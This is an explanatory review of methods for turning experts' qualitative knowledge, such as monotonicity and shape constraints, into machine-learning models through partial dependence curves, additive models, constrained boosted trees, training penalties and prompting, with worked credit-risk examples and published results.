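# Turning experts' qualitative knowledge into target explanation functions for machine-learning models

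## What an expert can say and what an explanation curve shows

Machine-learning models learn from data how an outcome depends on a set of inputs, and what they learn can contradict what experts know. A doctor expects survival to fall as cancer stage rises, and a loan officer expects the risk of default to rise with missed payments. Such knowledge gives a direction or a shape but seldom a formula, so it is hard to put into a model directly. One of several methods for doing so uses the explanation of an existing model. It starts from a base model, which has been trained on data but not yet corrected by an expert. It then summarises how the base model's predictions depend on one feature (an input variable such as age or income) in an explanation curve. The method corrects this curve using the expert's statement, and the corrected curve becomes the target for the model. "Target explanation function"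 is a description of this target, which has no established name in the literature.

In an invented example, a bank has a model that predicts the probability that an applicant will default on a loan. When the number of past-due payments is set to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn for every applicant, the average predicted risk is 0.10, 0.18, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.27. An expert in lending knows that the risk should not be lower at two past-due payments than at one, though she cannot say what it should be at two. The curve drops by 0.03 between one and two payments, and again between three and four. Her knowledge is enough to reject the curve but not to replace it, because infinitely many sequences of five numbers never decrease.

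Real models have the same defect. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) trained boosted decision trees on the records of 68,345 prostate cancer patients to predict survival ten years after treatment. Clinicians expect survival to fall as tumour stage, the level of prostate-specific antigen and the secondary Gleason pattern (a grade of how abnormal the cancer cells are) increase. The model's average prediction instead rose and fell along each of these features, even in ranges with many patients. Forcing the model to be monotone in them left its test score unchanged, at an area under the ROC curve of 0.77 (0.5 is chance, 1 a perfect ranking). The score therefore favoured neither model, and clinicians' knowledge could be used to choose between them.

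### Three grades of knowledge

Experts differ in how much of a function they can specify without data. An expert who knows the exact function could write down the risk for every number of past-due payments, say 0.10 + 0.05k for k payments, and would need no data for this feature. An expert who knows only a parametric form could say that the risk is a + bk, or that it is a·log(age) + b, without knowing the constants a and b. An expert who knows only a shape could say that the curve rises, or that it rises and then flattens, but could not give a formula.

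*Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, 2026) compares training neural networks with the exact function and with only its parametric form. In one artificial test problem, two inputs x₀ and x₁ have the joint effect 10 sin(πx₀x₁). In some runs the training procedure receives this function with its constants; in others it receives only the sine form and has to estimate the constants during training. Claes and colleagues introduce the weaker version because perfect knowledge may be unrealistic. But even then, a surgeon or a loan officer would have to know that the effect follows a sine and not a parabola, which is a lot to expect. Knowledge of an effect's general shape is far easier to obtain. *Compensating data shortages in manufacturing with monotonicity knowledge* (2020) describes the direction of an effect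 as an important and common type of expert knowledge.

Vallon and colleagues asked five clinicians in a survey how an increase in each feature affects the probability of survival if the other features stay the same. When a majority answered that it always raises or always lowers survival, the team discussed the feature further with its main clinical collaborator. This process identified nine of the model's 23 features, all of them lowering survival: age, comorbidity, four measures of cancer stage, antigen level and the two Gleason patterns. A majority of five clinicians is weak evidence that an effect always holds, though few doctors would dispute that a more advanced tumour is bad for survival.

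Link, Poursanidis and colleagues (2022), in *Capturing and incorporating expert knowledge into machine learning models for quality prediction*, showed the expert graphs from a first model instead. They fitted a polynomial to 125 measurements of a brushing process, in which a rotating brush grinds a metal workpiece. For each input they chose two graphs, one through a region close to the data, where the model deserves some confidence, and one through a region far from it. A process specialist noticed predictions of surface roughness well below what the process can achieve, and a curve that bent the wrong way as the workpiece turned faster. He specified the shapes he expected, and the team trained a new model with those shapes. Experts probably find it easier to object to a wrong curve than to describe a right one from scratch, but they may overlook errors in the first model that don't look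 odd.

### Shapes as inequalities

A shape constraint is a qualitative condition on a function, such as increasing or convex, with no values given. It must be written as a set of inequalities before a computer can use it. Poursanidis, Link and colleagues (2024) do this before training in *Incorporating Shape Knowledge into Regression Models*. For a feature that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, the step in the function f from k to k+1 is d(k) = f(k+1) − f(k). The common shapes can then be written as conditions on these steps.

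| Shape | Condition for every k | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | d(k) ≥ 0 | a taxi fare as the distance grows |
| Convex | d(k+1) ≥ d(k) | a car's braking distance as its speed grows |
| Concave | d(k+1) ≤ d(k) | the height of a thrown ball over time |
| Levelling off | 0 ≤ d(k+1) ≤ d(k) | the temperature of a cold drink in a warm room |

"Increasing" here allows flat stretches. The credit curve has steps of +0.08, −0.03, +0.15 and −0.03, so it breaks the condition twice. It is also neither convex nor concave, because its steps don't consistently grow or shrink. A concave function can still fall, as in the ball example, so levelling off also requires the function to be increasing. The inequality for levelling off is weaker than the everyday meaning of the phrase. A straight line satisfies it because its steps never grow, and so does a logarithm, even though it never stops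 rising. An expert who means a real plateau has to add a further condition, such as a limit on the size of the last step.

For smooth functions, derivatives take the place of steps. Link and colleagues write "increasing" as ∂f/∂x ≥ 0 and "convex" as ∂²f/∂x² ≥ 0, and require these inequalities to hold at every point of the input range, whatever values the other inputs take. This gives infinitely many inequalities, which an ordinary optimiser cannot check one by one. Poursanidis and colleagues recommend an algorithm that handles the infinite set adaptively and guarantees strict compliance, while *Hard Shape-Constrained Kernel Machines* (2020) replaces the infinite set with a finite set of stricter conditions.

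The brushing specialist, for example, required roughness to stay between 0.1 and 0.5 micrometres. It also had to fall with cutting time along a convex curve, so that each further second of brushing smooths the metal less than the one before. For the rotation speeds of brush and workpiece, he wanted convex curves with a limited "rebound", meaning that after falling from its left end to its lowest point, a curve may climb back by at most half of the fall. In symbols, f(b) − m ≤ r · (f(a) − m), where a and b are the left and right ends of the range, m is the minimum and r is one half. The rebound limit describes a shape but includes a numerical value, so the two kinds of knowledge cannot always be sharply separated.

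The retrained model satisfied every item on the list. Link and colleagues also trained a Gaussian process, a flexible method that suits small datasets, without constraints. Its curve bent the wrong way along the workpiece speed, but its root-mean-square error in cross-validation was smaller, at 0.017 micrometres against 0.026 for the retrained model. Agreement with an expert is therefore not evidence of accuracy by itself. The flexible model may also owe its advantage to peculiarities of the 125 measurements from one set-up, which a comparison within the same data cannot rule out.

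### Partial dependence and other explanation curves

The five numbers of the credit example are a partial dependence curve, the kind of explanation curve that matters most for target functions. Partial dependence is a model's average prediction when one feature takes a chosen value and the other features keep their observed values. For a chosen value v it is

A(v) = (1/n) · [f(v, z₁) + f(v, z₂) + … + f(v, zₙ)]

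where f is the model, n the number of applicants and zᵢ everything the bank knows about applicant i apart from the feature in question. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the bank has three applicants.

| Applicant | Actual past-due payments | Prediction with the number set to 1 | Prediction with the number set to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| B | 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| C | 4 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
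| Average | | 0.18 | 0.15 |

At two past-due payments, the partial dependence is (0.05 + 0.12 + 0.28) / 3 = 0.15. None of the three applicants has two past-due payments, but the calculation sets the number to two for each of them and leaves income, age and their other features unchanged. Repeating the calculation for each number of past-due payments gives the whole curve. Vallon and colleagues did this for every value that a feature takes in their dataset, using 17,087 test patients instead of three applicants.

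Claes and colleagues work out two simple cases in which knowledge about a feature's effect carries over to this average, the partial dependence. If the feature's effect is added to that of the other features, the partial dependence equals the effect plus a constant. If the effects are multiplied, it equals the feature's effect times a constant, plus a second constant that is zero for a pure product. In both cases, an expert who knows the form of the effect also knows the form of the curve, up to its scale and height. This is not guaranteed when features interact in more complicated ways.

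Each row of the table, extended over all values of the feature, is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows the prediction for one case as that feature alone varies. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these curves because averaging can hide what a model does. In the table, the average dips between one payment and two only because applicant C's predicted risk falls by 0.11, while the other two applicants' risks rise slightly. A rising partial dependence curve can also hide falling ICE curves, so it does not prove that the model is monotone for each applicant. In an extreme example from the paper, which uses simulated data, an input has a slope of +5 for about half of the cases and −5 for the rest. The partial dependence curve of a model fitted to 1,000 such cases is nearly flat, as if the input did not matter, but the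 ICE curves split into a rising group and a falling one.

Correlated features cause a different problem. Applicants with four past-due payments rarely have an excellent credit score, but partial dependence includes the model's predictions for such people. Apley (2016) objects in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* that a flexible model cannot be expected to predict reliably so far outside its data. His alternative, accumulated local effects, uses small changes near real cases. To measure the step from one past-due payment to two, the method takes only applicants whose true number lies in that interval, computes how much each prediction changes over the step, and averages the changes. Adding up the averages from left to right gives the curve, which Apley centres on zero. The curve shows how risk changes with the feature, but not the absolute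 level of risk.

A SHAP value is one feature's share of a single prediction, computed by the Shapley formula from game theory. A SHAP dependence plot shows that share against the feature's value, with one dot per person. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) proposes it as a richer alternative to partial dependence. The dots form a cloud where the feature interacts with others. In that paper's mortality model, high blood pressure adds more to the predicted risk of a young person than to that of an old one, so the dots for people with the same blood pressure sit at different heights. Without interactions, the dots form a line, and *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) reports that the plot then corresponds to the partial dependence plot.

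In a generalized additive model (GAM) the curves have another status altogether. Such a model has the form

g(prediction) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

with one curve fⱼ for each feature and a link function g, which in a credit model would turn a probability into log-odds. One can add a constant to any curve and subtract it from β₀ without changing a single prediction, and for that reason, as *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains, the curves usually have their average set to zero. They are the model and not a summary of it. Whoever redraws f₁ has changed every prediction that depends on x₁ and can see the full extent of the change, an advantage that *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) claims over editing through after-the-fact explanations. A partial dependence curve offers no such control, since many different models share the same average.

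### From the statement to a corrected model

The basic procedure is to fit a function that obeys the expert's statement to the base model's curve, then change the model until its own curve matches that function. The credit expert knows only that risk should not fall, so the target is the non-falling sequence closest to the curve in the least-squares sense. Isotonic regression gives this sequence as 0.10, 0.165, 0.165, 0.285, 0.285. If an expert also knew that the risk rises in a straight line, the target would be the least-squares line through the same five points, 0.108 + 0.046k, with both constants determined by the base model's curve. This line puts the risk at two past-due payments (k = 2) at 0.20 instead of 0.165.

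This division of labour makes the method appealing, but it is also a weakness, because the expert corrects only the part of the curve that her statement covers. The rest passes from the base model into the target unchecked. For example, if the base model underestimates every applicant's risk by a third, a target fitted to its curve will also be too low, and a statement about direction cannot reveal the error.

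Changing a model to fit a target explanation differs from constraining its predictions directly, as many methods do. *DIM* (2025), for example, adds a penalty to a neural network's training loss when predictions run against the expected direction in features that experts have selected, and *Prediction Rule Reshaping* (2018) alters a trained model so that its predictions become monotone or convex. Claes and colleagues make the same distinction between earlier work on monotone and convex networks, which imposes conditions on the function, and their own, which imposes them on the explanation, here the partial dependence. Their condition is looser because partial dependence is an average of the model's predictions. In the three-applicant example, the bank could repair the curve between one payment and two by raising the predictions for A and B while C's predicted risk still fell.

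One can also change only the explanation a user sees and leave the model as it is. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2022) does this for users who would not understand the technical features. Its method looks for a counterfactual explanation, a small change to a case that would reverse the model's decision, and adds a penalty for changes to features outside the user's knowledge. A patient at risk of diabetes might then be told to run thirty minutes longer and lose two kilograms, rather than to adjust his blood sugar by half a gram per litre. This is reasonable enough for making a decision intelligible, but it would be a mistake in the credit case, because smoothing the curve on a slide would still leave applicant C with a lower predicted risk at two past-due payments than at one. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh,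 Müller and colleagues, 2021) likewise separates knowledge that enters the explanation method from knowledge that enters the learning process. It has a separate category for methods that draw new knowledge from explanations and feed it back into the model, and correcting a model through its curve is closest to these.

In research on correcting models through explanations, people are usually asked which inputs should matter. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys systems in which users mark the relevant part of an image or raise and lower the weight of single words in an email filter. For a loan decision, the explanation might list the importance of job, salary and age, and a user might answer that age should count for less. Such feedback can stop a classifier from relying on a watermark in the corner of its training photographs.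 It could not repair the credit model, because the lending expert already agrees that past-due payments matter and objects to how the risk changes between one payment and two. As Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, an importance score is a single number, while a curve describes a feature's contribution over its whole range.

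## Monotonicity as a constraint on the model itself, from 2005

A modeller can use an expert's statement that the prediction should rise or fall with an input without drawing an explanation curve. The modeller writes the statement as a condition on the predictions and considers only models that meet it. Researchers did this in the 1990s for rule learners, decision trees and neural networks. *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich, 2012; first presented at a conference in 2005) extended the idea to Bayesian networks for problems with very few examples, where knowledge has to make up for the lack of data.

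### A statement as an inequality between probabilities

A Bayesian network represents variables as nodes, with arrows to each node from the variables that influence it (its parents). Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Suppose a bank's network has arrows from past-due payments and income to loan outcome, and the data give these probabilities for middle-income applicants.

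| Past-due payments | Repays on time | Repays late | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The lending expert says that more past-due payments make a worse outcome more likely. Altendorf and colleagues express such statements as first-order stochastic dominance. For every outcome, the probability of doing at least that well must not rise as the number of past-due payments rises. The probability of repaying on time meets this condition because it falls from 0.70 to 0.65, but the probability of repaying at all, on time or late, violates it by rising from 0.90 to 0.92. The condition must also hold for every combination of the other parents' values, here every income group. This is stricter than requiring a rising partial dependence curve.

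The fitting algorithm starts from the observed frequencies and keeps them if they satisfy every inequality. Otherwise it maximises

log-likelihood − w · (sum of all δ²)

where δ is the amount by which an inequality fails (0.02 in the table, and zero for inequalities that hold) and w is a weight. If the best solution still breaks an inequality, the algorithm raises w and searches again.

When the data contradict the expert, the constrained fit makes the groups equal. For example, if 18 of 100 applicants with one past-due payment default but only 15 of 100 with two, both groups receive a risk of 0.165, as they did under isotonic regression for the credit curve. The second past-due payment then makes no difference, which the expert may not have meant. Altendorf and colleagues therefore also tried requiring a minimum difference, or margin, between neighbouring groups. But the expert never supplied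 this number, and it cannot be large because the differences add up. With two parents of three values each, four steps lead from the lowest combination to the highest. Since probabilities range from 0 to 1, the margin cannot exceed 0.25.

They tested the method on five public data sets of 306 to 1,728 cases, covering car mileage, car purchases, diabetes, breast cancer diagnosis and survival after breast cancer surgery. They drew the arrows and chose the directions from common knowledge and earlier publications, without looking at the data. For instance, a heavier car should get fewer miles per gallon. They then trained each model on between 1 and 50 examples, with 50 random draws for each size, and measured accuracy on a held-out third of the data.

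Without a margin, the constrained network matched or beat the same network without constraints at nearly every training size. On the mileage data, its advantage was larger when Altendorf and colleagues cut numerical features into more than two ranges, probably because finer tables leave fewer examples for each row. With a margin, accuracy improved less as the training set grew. They plot the accuracies without listing them, so the size of the gain is hard to state. They conclude that constraints help most with fewer than ten examples, but they also report frequent ties between the two networks at small training sizes. So some of the advantage over simpler classifiers must come from the network's arrows, which also encode expert knowledge.

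For the surgery data, the team had wrongly assumed that survival falls with age. In the 306 records, old patients survived about as often as young ones. A simple classifier without constraints, and even a rule that always predicts the more common outcome, did better than the knowledge-based networks up to the largest training size. The constraint could not reveal the error, because it is designed to override data that conflict with it.

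The size of the tables is another limit. Altendorf and colleagues started with ten data sets but dropped five, in which some nodes had eight to eleven parents. A node with ten parents of three values each needs a table with 59,049 rows, and the inequalities involve every row.

### A menu of shapes for additive models

Generalized additive models avoid such tables. Raising one feature changes the prediction only through that feature's own curve, so a condition on the curve holds for every case. Chen and Samworth (2018), in *Generalised additive and index models with shape constraints*, let the modeller pick one of nine shapes for each feature. A curve can be linear, increasing, decreasing, convex or concave, or it can be convex or concave and also increasing or decreasing. For example, the modeller would choose "concave and increasing" for a curve that "rises and then levels off".

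The method chooses the curves that make the observed outcomes most likely among all curves with the chosen shapes. An ordinary additive model also needs a setting for how smooth each curve should be, because an unconstrained curve would fit the noise in the data. Chen and Samworth's method needs no such setting, since the shapes alone keep the curves from wiggling. Chen and Samworth also prove that the estimated curves approach the true ones as the data grow, provided that the true function is continuous and additive and has the stated shapes. If the expert has chosen a wrong shape, the method cannot find the true function, however much data it has.

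An expert also has to know which scale the shape applies to. In a credit model, the curves add up to log-odds, not a probability. An increasing curve still gives an increasing probability, but a concave curve may not give a concave one. A lender who says risk levels off is probably thinking of the probability.

Shape constraints can also exclude less than one would expect. The five uneven risks of the credit example (0.10, 0.18, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.27) are the sum of an increasing sequence (0.10, 0.18, 0.18, 0.33, 0.33) and a decreasing one (0, 0, −0.03, −0.03, −0.06). Any sequence can be split this way. Chen and Samworth use this to show that a more general model, which learns mixtures of features as the inputs to its curves, can fit any data perfectly with one increasing and one decreasing curve. The same can happen in an ordinary additive model if two of its features rank the cases almost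 identically and the expert has given them opposite directions.

An increasing curve fitted by maximum likelihood alone usually looks like a staircase. The software package scam produces smooth curves instead, and Pya Arnqvist (2024), in *On some extensions of shape-constrained generalized additive modelling in R*, explains how. The package builds a curve from overlapping bumps, each multiplied by a coefficient, and the curve rises if the coefficients rise. It obtains rising coefficients γ from unrestricted numbers β:

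γ₁ = β₁, γ₂ = γ₁ + exp(β₂), γ₃ = γ₂ + exp(β₃), and so on.

An exponential is always positive, so the curve rises whatever values the optimiser tries. For example, β = (0.1, −3, −2) gives coefficients of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.29. The package also offers other shapes, such as surfaces for two interacting features and an increasing curve that passes through zero at one end.

Pya Arnqvist applies a monotonicity constraint to the growth of 79 spruce trees. The unconstrained curve dips between days 400 and 500, although trees do not normally shrink. Requiring the curve to increase removes the dip. In a second example, using 669 records of diabetic patients, she requires that the joint effect of blood sugar and body mass index on the risk of eye damage never falls as body mass index grows. This constraint slightly worsens the Akaike information criterion, a score that weighs a model's fit against its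 complexity, but she accepts that for a more plausible curve.

### How boosted trees keep a direction

Many models for tabular data are boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by questions such as "more than one past-due payment?" and assigns a value to each final group, or leaf. Boosting adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the sum so far. Altendorf and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that a tree can violate monotonicity even when the training data do not. The algorithm therefore needs an explicit rule to enforce monotonicity.

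Suppose risk must rise with the number of past-due payments, and a possible split in a decision tree separates applicants with at most one past-due payment from those with more. If the average risk is 0.12 in the first group and 0.20 in the second, the algorithm allows the split. If the second group's average were 0.10, the algorithm would discard the split and try another.

Checking each split by itself is not enough, because later splits on income could give low-income applicants a risk of 0.25 with one past-due payment but only 0.18 with two. The algorithm therefore also chooses a value between 0.12 and 0.20, say 0.16, as a ceiling for all leaves in the first group and a floor for all leaves in the second. Each tree then keeps the required direction, and so does their sum.

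The limits are stricter than monotonicity requires. The right risk estimate for poor applicants might be 0.18 with one past-due payment and 0.30 with two. These values are in the right order, but the ceiling of 0.16 rules out 0.18. Later trees can partly correct this.

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) describes restricted splits and bounded leaves as the main mechanism in two popular libraries, XGBoost and LightGBM. A third library, CatBoost, also adjusts the leaf values after each round of boosting. The user only has to mark each numerical feature as increasing, decreasing or free.

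### The accuracy lost in credit models

Koklev measured how much predictive performance models lose under such constraints, using five public data sets for credit default and bankruptcy. For each data set and library, he trained one model with constraints and one without, using the same training cases and procedure for choosing settings. His "price of monotonicity" is the relative loss in a score. For example, a 2.4% loss in the area under the ROC curve (AUC) lowers it from 0.90 to about 0.88. He also compared Brier scores, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better. The table gives averages over the three libraries, with the range in brackets.

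| Data set | Training cases | Constrained features | AUC lost | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% (0.0 to 0.1) | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% (0.1 to 0.2) | 0.4% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% (−0.5 to 1.1) | 0.9% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% (0.8 to 1.2) | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% (2.0 to 2.9) | 12.9% |

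The constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest data sets, which agrees with what Vallon and colleagues found for their cancer patients. The German figures are too uncertain to interpret, because only 300 cases remained for testing. The exception is the Polish companies, where the loss in AUC looks modest but the predicted probabilities became much worse. Banks rely on such probabilities when they set interest rates or capital reserves.

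Koklev suspects that 41 constraints are too many for the roughly 7,000 training cases in the Polish data. He also deliberately reversed all the directions and retrained XGBoost. The loss in AUC rose from 0.2% to 21.2% on Give Me Some Credit and from 0.8% to 5.6% on Taiwan Credit, as one would expect if the original directions were right. On the Polish data, the loss was only 1.6 times the original loss. Koklev concludes that constraints in either direction reduce AUC on this data set. It seems at least as likely that some of the 41 directions are wrong, or hold over only part of a feature's range.

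Koklev measured the small losses elsewhere using carefully chosen constraints. He checked each direction against the training data and left features with unclear effects, such as age, unconstrained. An expert's unchecked list could lead to larger losses. Koklev also split each data set into training and test cases only once and computed his confidence intervals by resampling only the test cases, so the intervals don't show how much the results would change with other training data.

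### When there are many features

Imposing correct knowledge can also make predictions worse if the method is too coarse. *Isotonic surrogate modeling for computer experiments with many input variables* (Kim and Mak, 2026) studies engineering simulations so slow that engineers replace them with a fast statistical model, called a surrogate. One simulation computes how far an aircraft wing bends given the air pressure and ten loads along the wing. Increasing any of these eleven inputs bends the wing further, so the direction of each input's effect is certain.

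Kim and Mak trained surrogates on 110 runs of the simulation and repeated this 20 times. They compared a standard Gaussian process, which does not use the directions, with two existing methods that enforce them. Both monotone methods had a larger median error than the standard one, although they had done better on an artificial test problem with only two inputs.

The likely reason is that these methods represent the function on a coarse grid. Ten grid points for each of ten inputs would require ten billion building blocks for one of the methods. Kim and Mak allowed half an hour of computation, which was enough for only two points per input, or 2,048 blocks for the wing. The coarse grid apparently reduced accuracy more than the directions improved it. More computing time might change the ranking, but the number of blocks grows too fast for this to help much.

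Their own model gives each input a separate curve, as in an additive model, and passes the sum through one more increasing curve that it also learns from the data:

f(x) = g(h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h₁₁(x₁₁))

This model had a clearly smaller error than the standard Gaussian process on the wing. Its error also shrinks faster with more data than that of an earlier method, which allows any monotone function of d inputs. The earlier method's error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of runs, so with eleven inputs, halving it would take about 8,000 times as many runs. The new model's error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many.

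The faster rate applies only if the true function has the assumed form. When it doesn't, Kim and Mak add an unconstrained term to capture what the curves miss, but the sum may not be monotone. They suggest testing the fitted model for violations and, if there are any, refitting it with a smaller unconstrained term.

### Penalties and prompts

A penalty can push a model towards a direction without a special model class. The penalty in *DIM* works with any neural network. Training proceeds in batches, here of 256 cases. For each feature that should have an increasing effect, the method fits a straight line by least squares to the network's own current predictions in the batch. This reference line has the slope a = Cov(x, f̂) / Var(x), where x is the feature and f̂ the prediction. The method then sorts the batch from the lowest prediction to the highest and scores each pair of neighbours:

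violation = max(0, a · Δx − Δf̂)

Here Δx and Δf̂ are the changes in the feature and in the prediction from one case to the next. Suppose the line rises by 0.05 per past-due payment. One case has no past-due payments and a predicted risk of 0.10, and the next has three and a predicted risk of 0.12. The line rises by 0.15 between them and the prediction by 0.02, so the violation is 0.13. The method squares all violations, averages them over the batch, multiplies the average by a weight λ and adds the result to the training loss.

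This score doesn't quite measure what an expert means by "increasing". The two applicants also differ in income and everything else, so the small gap between them may be correct. If the applicant with three past-due payments had the lower predicted risk, Δx would be −3 and the violation zero, even though this pair contradicts the expert's expectation. Such reversals add to the penalty only indirectly, through larger jumps elsewhere in the sorted batch. The score also penalises a curve that rises and then levels off, in the places where it is flatter than the reference line, a bias that *DIM* acknowledges. If the predictions fell in a straight line as the feature rose, the reference line would fall with them and the penalty would be zero.

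The team tested the method on ride-hailing trips between 67,498 pairs of districts in Chicago, using four networks and five features, such as the number of jobs per area at the destination. For each of the 20 combinations of network and feature, the team's results table shows only the best of five penalty weights. The mean squared error fell in 19 combinations, by up to 36%, and rose by 2% in one, although the team writes that all 20 improved. For one of the four networks, the mean absolute error rose for all five features.

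These gains may be largely chance. For the simplest network and the number of commuters from home to work, the squared error was 14.4 without a penalty, 12.3 with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 21.0 with a weight of 0.4. If the error varies this much, the best of five attempts will often beat the result without a penalty, even when the penalty does not help. The results tables also list only prediction errors, so they do not show whether the networks became more monotone.

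In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) state the monotonicity constraint in plain words, in a prompt to the large language model GPT-5. The prompt lists the features that should have a monotone effect and the direction of each. They also give GPT-5 the training data and tools for building, inspecting and editing a decision tree. GPT-5 works on the tree for up to 20 rounds, and the finished tree then makes predictions without it.

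The team measures monotonicity by checking the ICE curves of the constrained features for violations. If A cases show at least one violation and B cases show none, the monotonicity index is (B − A) / (B + A). It is 1 if no case has a violation, 0 if half of them do, and −1 if all do. Each cell in the table below lists accuracy first and the index second. Accuracy is the AUC, except for the blog data, where it is the root-mean-square error and lower is better.

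| Data set | Ordinary tree, no constraint | Tree built by GPT-5 | One constrained LightGBM tree | 100 constrained LightGBM trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.67 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 1.00 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.62 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 1.00 |
| Loan default | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.69 / 1.00 | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 1.00 |
| Blog feedback | 0.21 / 0.74 | 0.15 / 0.99 | 0.18 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 1.00 |

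The trees built by GPT-5 were almost perfectly monotone, with violations in about one case in 200 on the blog data and none on the other data sets. The comparison includes no GPT-5 tree built without the monotonicity request, so it is unclear how much the prompt contributed. If the only requirement is the direction of an effect, there is little reason to prefer prompting, because a single constrained LightGBM tree guarantees monotonicity and was slightly more accurate on three of the four data sets. Prompting is more useful for requirements that no library offers as a setting. For example, Yakushev and colleagues used a prompt to include a feature that was missing from the training data.

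### What the constraint guarantees and what it needs

Constrained additive models and constrained boosted trees guarantee the direction of a feature's effect for every case, including combinations of features that never occur in the data. Raising only the number of past-due payments never lowers anyone's predicted risk, so the ICE curves and the partial dependence curve never fall. The drop in applicant C's predicted risk could not occur in such a model. A penalty or a prompt can at best make violations rarer, so someone has to check the finished model for them.

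The expert has to state the constraint before training begins, so an expert who notices a problem only in the finished model has to train it again. The model class also has to support the constraint. The boosting libraries accept a direction, increasing or decreasing, but not a shape such as "rises and then levels off". Additive models accept both but leave out interactions unless the modeller adds them.

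Each new statement also requires the training data and full retraining. The retrained model can differ from the old one in places the expert never mentioned, because all its parts adapt to the constraint together. For a bank that has already tested and approved a model, this may be a bigger obstacle than a small loss in accuracy. If that model is additive, the bank can avoid retraining by editing the learned curves directly.

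## Reading learned curves and making them monotone, 2018 to 2023

An expert has to notice that a curve is wrong before anyone can edit it. Between 2018 and 2023, several groups built methods in which experts first look at a model's curves and then state what they know.

### Checking a neural network's curves

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in explainable machine learning with data on about 10,000 borrowers. FICO encouraged participants to make their models monotone in 16 features. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network on these data without constraints and checked whether its predictions still moved in the expected direction for each of the 16 features.

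A neural network has no separate curve for each feature, so the team approximated it with an additive model. They replaced the borrowers' actual outcomes with the network's outputs F(x) and looked for the curves h that minimise the average of

[F(x) − h₀ − h₁(x₁) − h₂(x₂) − … − hₘ(xₘ)]²

over the training cases. This technique, known as distillation, yields curves that describe what the network has learned, whether or not it is true. To test this, the team took data on bicycle rentals, added 1 to the outcome wherever humidity was between 55 and 65, and retrained the network. A matching bump appeared in the humidity curve.

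Distillation needs the network's outputs only for real cases, whereas partial dependence also uses unlikely combinations of features. On a separate set of loans, the distilled curves together predicted the network's risk score with a root-mean-square error of 1.7 points, compared with 3.9 for the partial dependence curves. On the FICO data, the two methods had almost the same error.

Fifteen of the 16 curves ran in the required direction. The exception was "Months Since Most Recent Trade Open", the time since a borrower last opened a credit account. Predicted risk should fall as this time grows, but the curve rose. Partial dependence and two other explanation methods also gave a rising curve. The team then varied the feature across its whole range for every borrower and recomputed the predictions. For 70% of borrowers, predicted risk rose with the feature.

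So the average curve was right for most borrowers but wrong for 30% of them. Tan and colleagues describe this case-by-case check only for the feature that had failed, so some borrowers' predictions may also move the wrong way for the 15 features whose curves passed.

They do not explain why the network learned the wrong direction. One possible reason is that the data also contain the number of accounts opened in the last 12 months, which overlaps with the time since the latest account was opened. The network may have attributed too much risk to the number of accounts and compensated through the time since the latest one. Both curves would then be wrong, but an expert who looks at one curve at a time would object to only one of them.

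### Inspection sessions in manufacturing

Unlike Tan and colleagues, the process specialist in the brushing study had no list of directions to check against, and Link and colleagues had to decide which graphs to show him. A model with five inputs has infinitely many one-dimensional graphs, because each one depends on where the other four inputs are fixed. The team laid a grid over the input range and added up each grid point's distances to all 125 measurements. They selected the points with the smallest and largest totals and varied one input at a time from each. The point closest to the data had a brushing time of 106 seconds and a cutting depth of 0.84 millimetres. The most distant point, in a corner of the input range, had a brushing time of 480 seconds and a cutting depth of 0.25 millimetres. The expert can explore other graphs with sliders. He draws simple sketches of the curves he expects,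 and the team translates them into inequalities.

The resulting constraints did not make the polynomial less accurate. Its root-mean-square error in cross-validation was 0.0272 micrometres before the session and 0.0260 after, though the team also raised its degree from three to four. Poursanidis and colleagues report, however, that the first round of inspection missed some necessary constraints for the brushing process.

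In a later study of milling, they found the opposite problem, a conflict between the expert's constraints and the measurements. The model predicts surface roughness or cutting force when a rotating tool cuts aluminium, using the cutting speed, the feed per tooth and the friction coefficient of the tool's coating. There were 80 measurements for each of three alloys. The expert inspected an unconstrained polynomial and listed the shapes he expected, and the team trained a new model with those shapes as constraints. In the second round, this model had an unexpected shape along the friction coefficient, and a closer look revealed the conflict.

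The team dropped the constraints on friction, because a single coefficient does not fully describe how a coating behaves and its influence is hard to interpret, and the expert was satisfied in the third round. The published list of constraints still requires convex curves along every input, so the team may have dropped only the constraint on direction. Either way, the expert had made a claim about friction that he could not defend once he saw its consequences. If the team had interviewed him without showing him curves, the mistake would probably have stayed in the model.

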